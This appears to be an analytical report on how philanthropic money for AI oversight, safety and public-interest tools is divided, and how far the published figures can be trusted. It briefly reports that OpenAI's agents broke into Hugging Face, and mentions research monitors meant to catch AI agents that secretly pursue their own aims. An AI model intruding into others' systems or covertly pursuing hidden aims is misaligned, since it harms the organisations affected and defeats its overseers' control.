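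Foxglove, a legal campaign group, will use €160,000 to challenge the environmental impact of data centres, help newsrooms object when Google's AI summaries use their work without consent, and support more than 900 Amazon workers in a case about union-busting. Only part of this work is about AI, so even a fund with "AI" in its name does not clearly separate AI from other causes.

The fund also makes some very small grants. It offered €10,000 for grantees to respond together to sudden problems, and several used this to oppose facial recognition and similar surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary. When the European Commission began to "simplify" its technology laws, the fund paid an independent legal academic to identify which protections were at risk. A few thousand euros spent on this legal work may have helped campaigners more at that moment than another year-long project.

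In its new strategy for 2026 to 2030, the fund aims to "reclaim the direction of AI" for people, society and the planet. Eighteen partners have pledged €10 million, and the Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij has announced €1 million, which may be part of that total. If the €10 million has to last all five years, it provides €2 million a year before running costs, and the fund would have to raise more to keep distributing as much as it did in 2025.

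### Funders that cut back

While Humanity AI was being formed, other funding for digital rights was shrinking. In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division. Less than a year later it joined Humanity AI, promising to fund campaigns run by others.

Open Society Foundations, which took part in both NetGain and the 2023 announcement, is not among Humanity AI's founding partners. In 2023 it decided to cut at least 40% of its staff and end much of its work inside the European Union. The cuts hurt European groups in particular, because few other foundations made large grants for digital rights there. The European AI & Society Fund's total distribution for 2025 is only a small part of what a funder of Open Society's size can provide.

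The US government made even larger cuts. In early 2025 it cancelled most programmes at USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had supported independent media and digital rights groups in many countries. Most of that money had paid for things like secure communications and protection from censorship, and little had gone to work on AI. But the same organisations often do both, so a group that loses the grant covering its rent and security specialist may have to drop its AI work too, even if the foundation funding that work hasn't cut anything.

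Nobody has published an estimate of how much funding AI oversight lost through these cuts. Humanity AI's money won't reach many of the affected groups, because it is mainly for work in the United States. European groups also face growing hostility. The European AI & Society Fund reports that many public-interest organisations have been targeted with surveillance and some have had their offices raided. In 2025, a record 29 of its grantees asked for €5,000 grants for training and wellbeing, and about a fifth of the requests were to help individual staff cope with the work.

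## How much public-interest money pays for building AI tools?

While digital rights groups were losing funders, other donors promised much larger sums for AI tools in clinics, farms, schools and social services. These donors also describe their work as AI in the public interest, and some belong to the same coalitions as the funders of watchdog groups. At the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of the largest of these donors, nearly two thirds of the money listed for 2025 went to tools and data, and about a sixth went to governance and rights.

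### The McGovern Foundation's 149 grants

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* announces $75.8 million in grants for 2025 and lists the purpose and amount of all 149. These totals group the grants by what each mainly pays for.

| Main purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, including data and software | 90 | $40.9m | 64% |
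| Training and public understanding | 35 | $12.0m | 19% |
| Governance and rights | 24 | $10.5m | 17% |
| **Total** | **149** | **$63.4m** | **100%** |

The listed amounts add up to $12.4 million less than the headline figure. The foundation calls the headline figure "charitable spend", so it may include other costs, such as the in-house technical teams that advise grantees.

The application grants include $600,000 for Digital Green's AI advice to small farmers and $700,000 for Jhpiego, a health nonprofit, to expand a tool that scores the risk of HIV patients in Nigeria. Recidiviz received $850,000 for AI tools in American state prison and parole systems. The governance grants include $750,000 for Amnesty International's work on automated government and a new AI advocacy strategy, and $250,000 for TechTonic Justice to help low-income communities influence decisions about AI.

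Some grants could go in more than one row. The largest, $1.25 million for the Aspen Institute, pays for public understanding as well as policy debate. A United Nations office got $1 million to plan centres that would help countries catch up in AI. Both count as governance in the table, and moving them out would cut that share to 13%. Seven of the application grants, worth about $3 million, pay for software that helps journalists and human rights lawyers investigate governments and companies. Counting those as rights work would raise the share to 21%.

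Very little of the money is for testing or evaluating AI systems. Only five of the 149 grant descriptions mention testing or evaluating these systems or their risks, even counting the American Civil Liberties Union's tests for online discrimination. Those five grants total $2.9 million.

Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* describes the foundation as focusing less on new technology than on helping communities and public institutions build what they need. The grant list mostly supports this, since many application grants expand a tool that a nonprofit already has.

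### A billion dollars for caseworkers' tools

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group, Stand Together, the Valhalla Foundation and the financier John Overdeck launched NextLadder Ventures with a pledge of more than $1 billion over 15 years. Ballmer Group's *National Philanthropies Join Forces to Advance Economic Mobility and Access to Opportunity* (2025) says the money will back tools for low-income Americans facing a crisis such as illness or the loss of a job or home, and for the 1.6 million professionals who help them. Those professionals include public defenders, parole officers and social workers, according to The Week's *Funders commit USD 1B toward developing AI tools for frontline workers* (2025).

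The pledge averages about $67 million a year, but not all of it will be grants. NextLadder will also buy shares in companies and offer revenue-based financing, in which a recipient repays the money from future income. Some of the $1 billion could therefore return to NextLadder and be spent again. The launch announcement doesn't specify how much each donor will give or how much will go to businesses.

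Anthropic is NextLadder's first AI partner and offers free use of its Claude models and time with its staff. TechRadar's *A new Bill Gates charity foundation is spending $1bn* values this at $1.5 million a year, about 2% of NextLadder's average annual budget.

The donors want the tools designed around safety, privacy and community input. They will judge success by whether people have higher incomes, stronger support and more opportunity, which is a much better test than counting the tools built. But average incomes could rise even if a tool treated some people unfairly. For example, a bad recommendation to a parole officer could keep someone in prison. The announcement doesn't mention independent testing.

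### Current AI's slow start

Current AI, a nonprofit that wants to build a public alternative to commercial AI, launched in Paris in February 2025 as a "$400 million investment". Only part of that money is philanthropic. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names Google, Salesforce and the French government as core partners alongside the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations. France put in €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total. McGovern's 2025 grant list doesn't include Current AI, so the foundation's contribution may be part of the unexplained $12.4 million or belong to another year.

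Current AI's three priorities are data, open technology and accountability, which includes auditing. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* says Current AI will both "prevent the harms and harness the benefits" of AI. Current AI therefore covers both applications and oversight, but it has not published how it divides its money between them.

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch, giving $3.2 million to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. According to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, the projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory, and tools for auditing AI. The grants come to less than 1% of the $400 million. Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

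Current AI also builds tools itself. It worked with the Indian government's language unit to make a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without the internet. In July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations assembled in seven weeks. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person, and it shows users how much time and energy they have spent. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, said that scale "is not always the measure" when asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference.

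### Comparing this money with AI safety

The pledges for NextLadder, Current AI and Humanity AI total $1.9 billion, slightly more than the $1.85 billion that Manifund forecasts for AI safety in 2026. But the AI safety figure is for one year, while NextLadder's money is spread over 15 years and Humanity AI's over five.

How this funding compares with AI safety funding depends on what the money is for. NextLadder's yearly average and McGovern's listed grants come to about $130 million a year, not far below the $157 million that Coefficient Giving awarded for technical AI safety in 2025. But only McGovern's $10.5 million clearly pays for governance and rights, and Coefficient's technical grants were about fifteen times that amount.

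AI safety funders sometimes pay for tools too, as the FTX Future Fund did with Elicit, so a fair comparison would separate tool-building from other work in both AI safety and public-interest funding. The $1 billion promised in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* also needs to be divided by purpose, because it covers both curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks.

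### What funders ask applicants to build

How funders describe "AI for good" affects what applicants propose. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) examines how 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements described the problem, AI's role and the results funders wanted. The documents, dated 2017 to 2025, came from 23 foundations, nonprofits, companies and government agencies and represented about $410 million. The researchers found them through web searches, much as an applicant might.

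Most of the documents addressed very large problems, such as public health or economic development, and several presented AI as the solution before explaining the problem. A call from UNICEF's innovation fund, for example, suggested using satellite images to map schools and health centres, but didn't make clear who would benefit from the maps. Microsoft's announcement of a humanitarian programme called AI a "game changer" without saying which of the relief agencies' problems AI could or couldn't solve. Other documents described narrower problems and discussed possible harms as well as benefits.

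Funders often defined success as a technical product, though some also looked for benefits to the community. Many encouraged applicants to involve local people, but usually only by consulting them late in the project, when they could no longer change its aims.

Lin and colleagues studied only English-language documents and don't claim their sample is representative. They also selected programmes that apply AI to social problems, so their study can't show what share of all public-interest money goes to tools. But it shows that a funder can spend heavily on AI applications without learning much about what the intended users need.

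*Come to us first* (2024), a study of community organisations in AI projects, found that some projects never reached deployment because their funding did not last long enough. It recommends longer grants and letting community organisations help set priorities and decide what counts as success.

### Who checks the tools?

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) estimates dedicated funding for AI in developing countries at $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions. The paper gives no source or calculation, and it is unclear which institutions or year the estimate covers, or whether it counts pledges or payments. The estimate also appears to include development banks and government agencies, so it can't serve as a figure for philanthropy alone.

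More importantly, they say that, to their knowledge, none of these funders makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its money. They say the same of Current AI, Humanity AI and the McGovern Foundation. Both authors write for the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial arm sells audits, so they have an obvious interest in such a requirement. But any of the funders they name could refute the claim by publishing one grant agreement with that condition.

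They are less reliable on what the three funders pay for. They say the grants go to policy research, advocacy, journalism, AI literacy and community engagement, which is true of Humanity AI's first grants but not of most grants on McGovern's 2025 list. McGovern's money puts many AI systems into use, which makes the missing requirement more serious.

The United States government has a similar record. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a review of federal funding notices, identified 407 awards that paid for AI or encouraged recipients to use it. Only nine grant programmes had review criteria or conditions specific to AI.

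Evaluations of working systems are rare in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past decade in these regions, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

Eticas audited a system in an unnamed Latin American country that scored 3.9 million children to help officials decide which ones needed protection, and found flaws of a kind that can go unnoticed. The system got a high score, 0.94 out of 1, for its ability to rank children by risk, but at the threshold officials used, it missed about one in four of the children who were later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of its training data.

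The international institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but nobody published it. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when patients are getting worse. The auditors found that it was more likely to underestimate the danger to women aged 18 to 39. Funders chose to pay for both audits, and the auditors found problems in both systems that doctors or caseworkers needed to know about.

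### Do tools crowd out scrutiny?

Funders of applications argue that a useful service is itself a public good, especially where companies see little profit. NextLadder's donors say that too little capital reaches businesses and nonprofits serving low-income Americans, and that many professionals who help these Americans have far too many cases. Bdeir argues that companies build models in more languages to expand their markets, whether or not the speakers have agreed. McGovern's president, Vilas Dhar, adds that people shape a technology by how they use it, so communities should help create AI services and not just receive them.

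McGovern also holds an event, Fund.AI, where more than 150 foundations have discussed funding AI. In Fast Forward's *Five Big Ideas from Fund.AI*, one speaker warns that "society will lose" if philanthropy doesn't do enough. Fast Forward, which supports technology nonprofits, is not a neutral source, because it received $500,000 from McGovern in 2025.

The case for funding AI tools is strongest when people would otherwise have no alternative, as with an offline device for languages that commercial AI handles badly. It is weaker for a system that helps officials make decisions about people who can't refuse to be scored.

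There is little direct evidence for critics' worry that money for tools replaces money for scrutiny. The Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group already worked on poverty in the United States, and without NextLadder they would probably have funded other anti-poverty projects rather than audits of AI. The worry applies better to McGovern, which pays for tools and governance from the same budget, but its 2025 list alone can't show whether tools are taking a growing share.

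A more convincing criticism is that each new tool adds to the work of checking, which the tool's grant rarely covers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to include independent evaluation in each project's budget, in proportion to the system's power over people, and to require, before anyone knows the results, that they be published. Spending on evaluation would then rise along with spending on tools.

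If McGovern had set aside 5% of its 2025 application money for this, it would have had about $2 million, not much less than the €2.4 million that the European AI & Society Fund distributed that year. Spread evenly, the $2 million would come to only about $23,000 per project. It would make more sense to spend most of it on the riskiest systems, such as those used in prisons and hospitals, and very little on software that forecasts solar power.

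## What changes when the money comes from AI companies and their shareholders?

Some of the biggest new donors hold most of their wealth in AI shares. The largest is the OpenAI Foundation, which had a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and approved about $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026. Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away most of their fortunes. Donors like these could soon outspend everyone else in the field, but many of the researchers they might fund are studying risks that come from the same companies.

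### How shares become grants

A research group can't pay salaries with shares in a private company, so somebody has to sell them first. The shareholder can sell the shares and donate the proceeds, or donate the shares and let the charity sell them. In the United States, donating the shares usually saves more tax.

Many wealthy Americans use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that invests the donation and makes grants on the donor's advice. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, but the law sets no date by which the money must leave the account. Suppose an employee of an AI company puts $5 million of shares into such a fund in 2026. If the shares double in value before the fund sells them, the fund will have $10 million to give away. But if the employee recommends no grants until 2030, research groups will receive nothing from the fund before then, even though the employee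 donated the shares in 2026.

The date also depends on when shareholders can sell. While a company is private, they usually need the company's permission to sell. After it goes public, staff and early investors often have to wait about six months.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the business. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, more than the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation.

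Until then it had given away very little. The nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018 but only $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists grants of $7,610,333. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in 2025, nearly all of it in December.

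During the restructuring, the Foundation pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its name for protecting society against AI's risks. In March 2026, the Foundation's chair, Taylor, added a nearer target in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* of at least $1 billion over the following year for health, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

By late September the Foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and disbursed nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites. The Foundation counts approved agreements toward its $1 billion target, even if it has not yet paid the recipients. On 4 December TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief, reported that approvals over the previous eight months had reached $1 billion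 and that the Foundation had paid out several hundred million. By that measure, the Foundation met its target more than three months early.

A billion dollars is only about 0.6% of $167 billion. If the 5% payout rule for private foundations applied, the Foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the rule doesn't apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. The low rate may be reasonable for now, since the grants team is new and shares in a private company are hard to sell. The shares may soon become easier to sell. Inside Philanthropy reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, though it has not decided when.

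### Health, jobs, resilience and communities

The main sums that the Foundation has announced by programme add up to about $705 million.

| Programme | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250m | May 2026 |
| AI resilience | $130m | June 2026 |
| Public health data | $125m | September 2026 |
| Alzheimer's disease | $100m | April 2026 |
| Community nonprofits | $100m | 2025 and 2026 |
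| **Total** | **$705m** | |

The two health programmes account for 32% of this money, jobs for 35%, AI resilience for 18% and community nonprofits for 14%. The table omits a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services with AI, because the two funders' shares are unclear. Several amounts are minimums. According to Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the $250 million for jobs is an "initial" sum that also covers partnerships and the Foundation's own work.

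The health grants mostly support applications of AI. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that better models alone won't cure many diseases, because biology also needs new observations. One grantee, OpenADMET, will build open datasets and competitions to predict how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. CTD Commons will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drug programmes, which companies usually keep private. The University of North Carolina will measure features of hundreds of tumours to help researchers design personalised cancer vaccines. The case for charitable money is strong because no company has much reason to pay for data that its competitors can use.

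The community money goes through the People-First AI Fund. More than 3,000 nonprofits applied to its first round, and few of the winners were dedicated to technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). A Pittsburgh youth orchestra received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. The orchestra proposed to explore an app that would match a conductor's comments to the right moment in a rehearsal recording.

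OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients for the second round. They share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, compared with $195,000 each for the 208 groups in December 2025. One recipient, JustFix in New York, is exploring AI tools to help tenants understand rent records and fight eviction. Another, Honolulu Civil Beat, uses AI to make state legislative records easier to search. The grants are core funding, so the groups may use any company's AI or none.

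Most of these groups will use the money to try out AI or pay their ordinary costs, and few are likely to check AI systems on the public's behalf. A local newsroom might investigate a city's use of an algorithm, but the grant doesn't require it.

### The unpublished AI resilience grants

The Foundation's work on catastrophic risk falls under AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. Zaremba now considers alignment one part of a larger task, just as making electricity safe took insulated wires, building codes and independent testing laboratories.

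The programme covers four subjects:

- protection against engineered pandemics
- cybersecurity for organisations that can't afford much of it
- the safety of AI models, including human control over them
- AI's effects on young people

The last of these is mainly about near-term harms, and model safety is the closest to what most funders call AI safety. The Foundation hasn't said how it divides the money among the four. If it split the $130 million evenly, model safety would get about $33 million, less than half of Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research.

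In June, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, "to be shared publicly soon". By 1 November it had still not published a list, according to Manifund, and its news page in early November had no headline announcing the grants. By then the Foundation had named recipients of its health and community money.

The delay makes Manifund's forecast that the Foundation will give $250 million in AI safety grants in 2026 very uncertain. The forecast is nearly double the only figure the Foundation has given for AI resilience, a category that covers more than AI safety. The Foundation may have approved much more since June, but outsiders can't tell. It also doesn't take applications for AI safety work, so outsiders can't learn much from rejected applicants either.

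A shortage of staff is one innocent explanation. In August the Foundation described its resilience team as "still small", and it was hiring programme officers for model safety that autumn. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and the Foundation recruited Jacob Trefethen, who leads its health work, from Coefficient Giving. But the health team did publish examples of its grants, so staffing probably isn't the whole explanation.

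### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's shareholders could eventually matter as much as the OpenAI Foundation, and more of them come from effective altruism. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, a page on a reference site about AI risk, summarises a model of how much money this might produce. The model's risk-adjusted estimate is $27 billion to $76 billion for causes linked to effective altruism, or 7% to 20% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. That range is too wide for any research group to plan around, and the site gives its own analysis a quality score of 65 out of 100.

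If donors gave away the low estimate of $27 billion evenly over ten years, they would spend $2.7 billion a year, well above Manifund's $1.85 billion forecast for all AI safety funders in 2026. But effective altruists also support global health and animal welfare. If a third of the money went to AI safety, the field would receive about $900 million a year, slightly less than Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026.

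This money will probably take years to arrive. Anthropic has gone public, so its shareholders should find it easier to sell, and some large gifts could reach charities in 2027. But the founders may want to keep shares for influence over the company, and donor-advised funds can hold money indefinitely. A sudden sale by many insiders could also push down the share price and leave less to give. Coefficient is preparing for bigger donations in 2027 and 2028. That seems a sensible guess about when they might begin, but it is little help in predicting how long they will continue.

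The founders could also change their minds, since a public promise to give is much weaker than a grant agreement. Longterm Wiki discusses ways to help them follow through, including tax planning for donor-advised funds. Putting shares into such a fund early would stop the founders from spending the money on themselves, though charities might still have to wait for it.

### Gifts from the companies themselves

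AI companies also give directly, usually in much smaller amounts. Their main joint effort in AI safety has been the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023 with over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, along with the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

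The announcement names 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research would build monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims. SecureBio would test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University would compare people's performance on cybersecurity tasks with and without AI. These projects are useful to the companies as well as the public, because a good monitor or test can help a developer fix its models.

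An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. This put an industry body in charge of grants for research on its own members' products, although independent reviewers could still influence its choices. By November 2026 the fund had named no new recipients that year and appeared to be winding down, according to Manifund. It had spread little more than $10 million over about three years, so the companies never became a major source of grants through it.

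Other gifts consist mostly of the companies' own products. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing worth an average of $50 million a year for five years, but that is Nvidia's own valuation, and the gift will probably cost the company less. Computing is also less useful than money to a group that needs to hire people. Mercor, which runs a platform of paid experts, has promised $5 million for safety research. The money can cover experts' time on the platform, researchers' hours and the cost of using AI models. Startups that sell AI training data are not eligible.

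OpenAI made a much bigger promise in September 2026, committing $1 billion to cyberdefence. It will offer tools, training and technical help, first to operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This commitment comes from the company and is separate from the Foundation's $1 billion in grants. It came less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hospitals or water companies may benefit a great deal, but giving them OpenAI's tools also gives the company potential customers, so the programme is closer to corporate spending than to independent philanthropy.

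### What could the conflict of interest do?

The OpenAI Foundation's assets rise when investors think OpenAI will earn more. A grantee could lower the company's value by discovering a serious danger in OpenAI's models or persuading legislators to delay their release. A 1% fall would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months of 2026.

Money from AI companies and their shareholders can influence research even if nobody orders a researcher to keep quiet. Programme staff may prefer projects that OpenAI won't mind, and a group that hopes for another grant may soften a report or study a different company. The field could end up with plenty of technical research but too few people who argue that a product should not go on sale. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they wouldn't know which reports had gone unwritten.

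In December 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm invited proposals for $2 million of research on AI and mental health while it faced lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused delusions. Grantees who found such harms could strengthen the lawsuits against their funder. The OpenAI Foundation's work on young people may create the same conflict of interest with far more money at stake.

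By January 2026, nonprofits and other foundations had raised concerns about the Foundation's independence and accountability, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The grants published so far don't prove these concerns right. Health and community projects are less awkward for OpenAI than audits of ChatGPT would be, but a foundation with no AI shares might also choose to fund Alzheimer's research. The resilience grants would be better evidence, which is another reason their absence matters.

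Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the Foundation controls OpenAI. Most funders can only publish a worrying result and hope that the company acts, but the Foundation's directors could use it to change what OpenAI does, even at some cost to the endowment. One director, Paul Christiano, is well qualified to understand a warning about advanced AI. He joined the board in September 2026 and was one of the OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy in 2017. But control also makes the directors responsible for OpenAI's decisions, so a grantee who criticises the company may be criticising the people who approve the grant.

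Older foundations also have this problem to some degree, since an endowment invested across the American stock market probably includes some AI shares. But Ford or MacArthur can lose money on one AI company without much effect on its budget, while nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI.

### Limits on the conflict

A policy that Coefficient Giving set out in October 2026 deals with part of the problem. By default, the funder gives its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund's summary of the charity's account, Coefficient Giving could make several hundred million dollars' worth of these investments by the end of 2027, although nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

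If Coefficient pays for research that supports a strict AI law, and the law lowers the value of a company it invested in, the malaria charity will bear the loss. Coefficient also wants to prevent malaria deaths, so it still has some reason to want the shares to do well, but a much weaker one than if the shares funded its own grants.

As Coefficient describes it, the policy covers companies in which it and Good Ventures invest, but not any AI shares that their donors own personally. Chen's suspicion that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI companies therefore still matters. The words "by default" also allow exceptions. If Coefficient published a list of each investment and what happened to the shares, outsiders could check how often it makes exceptions.

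The Astralis Foundation goes further by refusing money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy. It also says that no single donor dominates. A grantee can therefore criticise Anthropic or OpenAI without wondering whether one of their employees paid for the work. But as Manifund describes the rule, an outside investor with a large holding in an AI company could still contribute.

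Groups that refuse this money will give up more if Anthropic's founders give as much as they have promised. Astralis hoped to raise about $100 million in 2026, and the low estimate for Anthropic's shareholders is 270 times that. Groups that audit the big AI companies have the strongest reason to refuse their shareholders' money, because their findings are little use if nobody trusts them. A group that trains nurses to prepare for a pandemic has much less reason to turn it down.

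Donors who want to fund audits anyway could sell their AI shares first and give the cash to a regrantor they can't overrule. The regrantor could promise auditors several years of core funding, so that an unwelcome report wouldn't put next year's salaries at risk. The OpenAI Foundation used outside advisers to review applications to its first community fund, but its own board made the final decisions.

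## How does the money divide, and how far can the figures be trusted?

In 2025 and 2026, work on catastrophic AI risk received several times as much philanthropic money as work on near-term harms and oversight. Reasonable ways of counting put the 2026 ratio anywhere from 2.5 to 15, and if AI tools count as public-interest technology, the two totals can be almost equal. Most of the disagreement between estimates comes from what funders publish, when they publish it and how they label it.

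### Four sources of figures

The obvious place to start is funders' grant databases, which usually give each grant's recipient, amount, date and a brief purpose, but each funder decides what to include. Coefficient, Ford and Packard list individual grants. Longview and Astralis publish so little that the best totals for them come from job advertisements.

US tax filings cover many more funders. Every American nonprofit except churches must report its finances on a Form 990. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022), in *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, extracted more than 10 million grants from 3.6 million of these forms for 2010 to 2019. They studied donations to science and universities, but anyone counting AI grants would face the same problems. Nonprofits choose their own category from a list of 26, and none of the four that the researchers used to find scientific organisations separates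 AI from other subjects. More organisations also filed online each year, which made giving appear to grow faster than it did. Among organisations with a return for every year from 2013 to 2018, funding still rose by 38%.

A tax form also lists the legal recipient, so Ford's grant to the Algorithmic Justice League would appear under Allied Media Projects. American forms are little help with Macroscopic, Astralis or Jan Beckers' foundation, which are Swiss, British and German respectively. The forms' great advantage is that private foundations must list what they paid during the year separately from what they approved for later. But a foundation can file its form for 2025 as late as November 2026.

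McAleese tallied AI safety grants for 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, so he subtracted those grants to avoid counting the same dollars twice. His figures cover only AI safety, so they can't show how its funding compares with funding for present-day AI harms or public-interest technology.

The most ambitious source is Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026. Manifund reports that by 1 November Trace covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Trace combines more than twenty sources, including tax forms, recipients' own announcements and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. AI assigns most of the labels for what each grant supports, and Manifund warns that these labels may be wrong. Manifund also enters a guess where a funder doesn't report its donations.

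Some of those guesses are large. Trace puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's total giving at $47 million but itemises only 9% of it, leaving about $43 million in lump estimates. Manifund labels each estimate, which is better than entering zero because the fund has clearly given away a lot of money. But a search of Trace for the fund's recipients would miss most of them.

Trace's list of sources doesn't include Ford, MacArthur, Packard or McGovern, though a few of their grants may appear in its data through tax forms. Nobody maintains a similar database for present-day AI harms and public-interest technology. Any comparison of the three areas therefore relies on a fairly thorough count for AI risk and patchy counts for the other two.

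### One funder, four totals for 2024

Honest counts of Coefficient Giving's 2024 funding differ widely. McAleese found $63.6 million, while Coefficient later reported $168 million. For technical work alone, someone who went through the database by hand counted $28 million, and Coefficient has since given a figure of $46 million.

Late publication explains part of the difference. Coefficient, like many funders, adds grants to its database months after approving them, under their original dates, and some grants never appear. Totals for the latest year therefore tend to be too low, which an analyst can easily mistake for a fall in funding. The person who counted $28 million concluded that Open Philanthropy's technical grants had dropped since 2022. They may have, but the missing grants would have exaggerated any drop.

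Comparing McAleese's figure of $63.6 million for 2024 with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for 2025 would also be a mistake. It would suggest that Coefficient's giving rose more than fivefold in a year, when Coefficient's own figures for both years show that it roughly doubled.

The database gives a higher total for 2025 than Coefficient does. It lists $324.3 million in Coefficient's main AI fund and $85 million in a second fund for catastrophic risks, about $409 million in all. Coefficient reports $351 million for AI safety, which is a narrower category and so should have a lower total. But $351 million is more than the main AI fund's total, even though that fund also covers policy. Either some grants are missing from the database, or Coefficient counts some of the second fund's grants as AI safety, or, probably, both. The figures also keep changing. In the two weeks before 1 October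 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, probably because Coefficient changed the dates or labels of some grants.

The 2026 data is much less complete. By early November the database listed 75 grants worth $240.6 million in the main AI fund for the year, although Coefficient had committed $352 million in August alone. The database omitted the awards to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman, which total about $240 million, as much as all the listed grants combined.

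Grants can be harder to trace when one organisation recommends them and another funds them. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) describes how the organisation began to support other funders at scale in 2024. When its staff recommend that one of those funders make a grant, the grant could appear in either organisation's records, in both or in neither.

Smaller funders' public grant records have similar gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but the chart on its managers' website shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The two sources' totals for 2025 match to the dollar, so the missing grants are from other years. BlueDot said it had made 1,181 small grants, but its searchable list contained 851 of them.

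Announced totals can also shrink. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its recommendations for the 2026 main round from $64.58 million to $63.13 million within about two weeks of publishing them. The $1.45 million cut was only about 2% of the round, but it was more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in all of 2025.

### Long grants and repeated dollars

Coefficient counts multi-year grants in full when it commits the money. Epoch AI's $68 million, for example, comes to about $23 million a year.

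Coefficient doesn't publish the average length of its grants, so the amount available to recipients in 2026 can only be estimated roughly. If the average grant lasts two years and recipients spend it evenly, they have half of the 2025 and 2026 commitments to spend in 2026, or about $675 million. If the average is three years, they have a third of the commitments from 2024 through 2026, or about $506 million. Both figures are well below the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The difference between commitments and spending will shrink when commitments grow more slowly.

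When funders regrant money, the same dollars can appear on several grant lists. In 2025 Coefficient awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, so adding BlueDot's grants to Coefficient's total probably counts some money twice. A dollar that Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund could appear on three or four lists, because the fund gave its remaining money to Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund.

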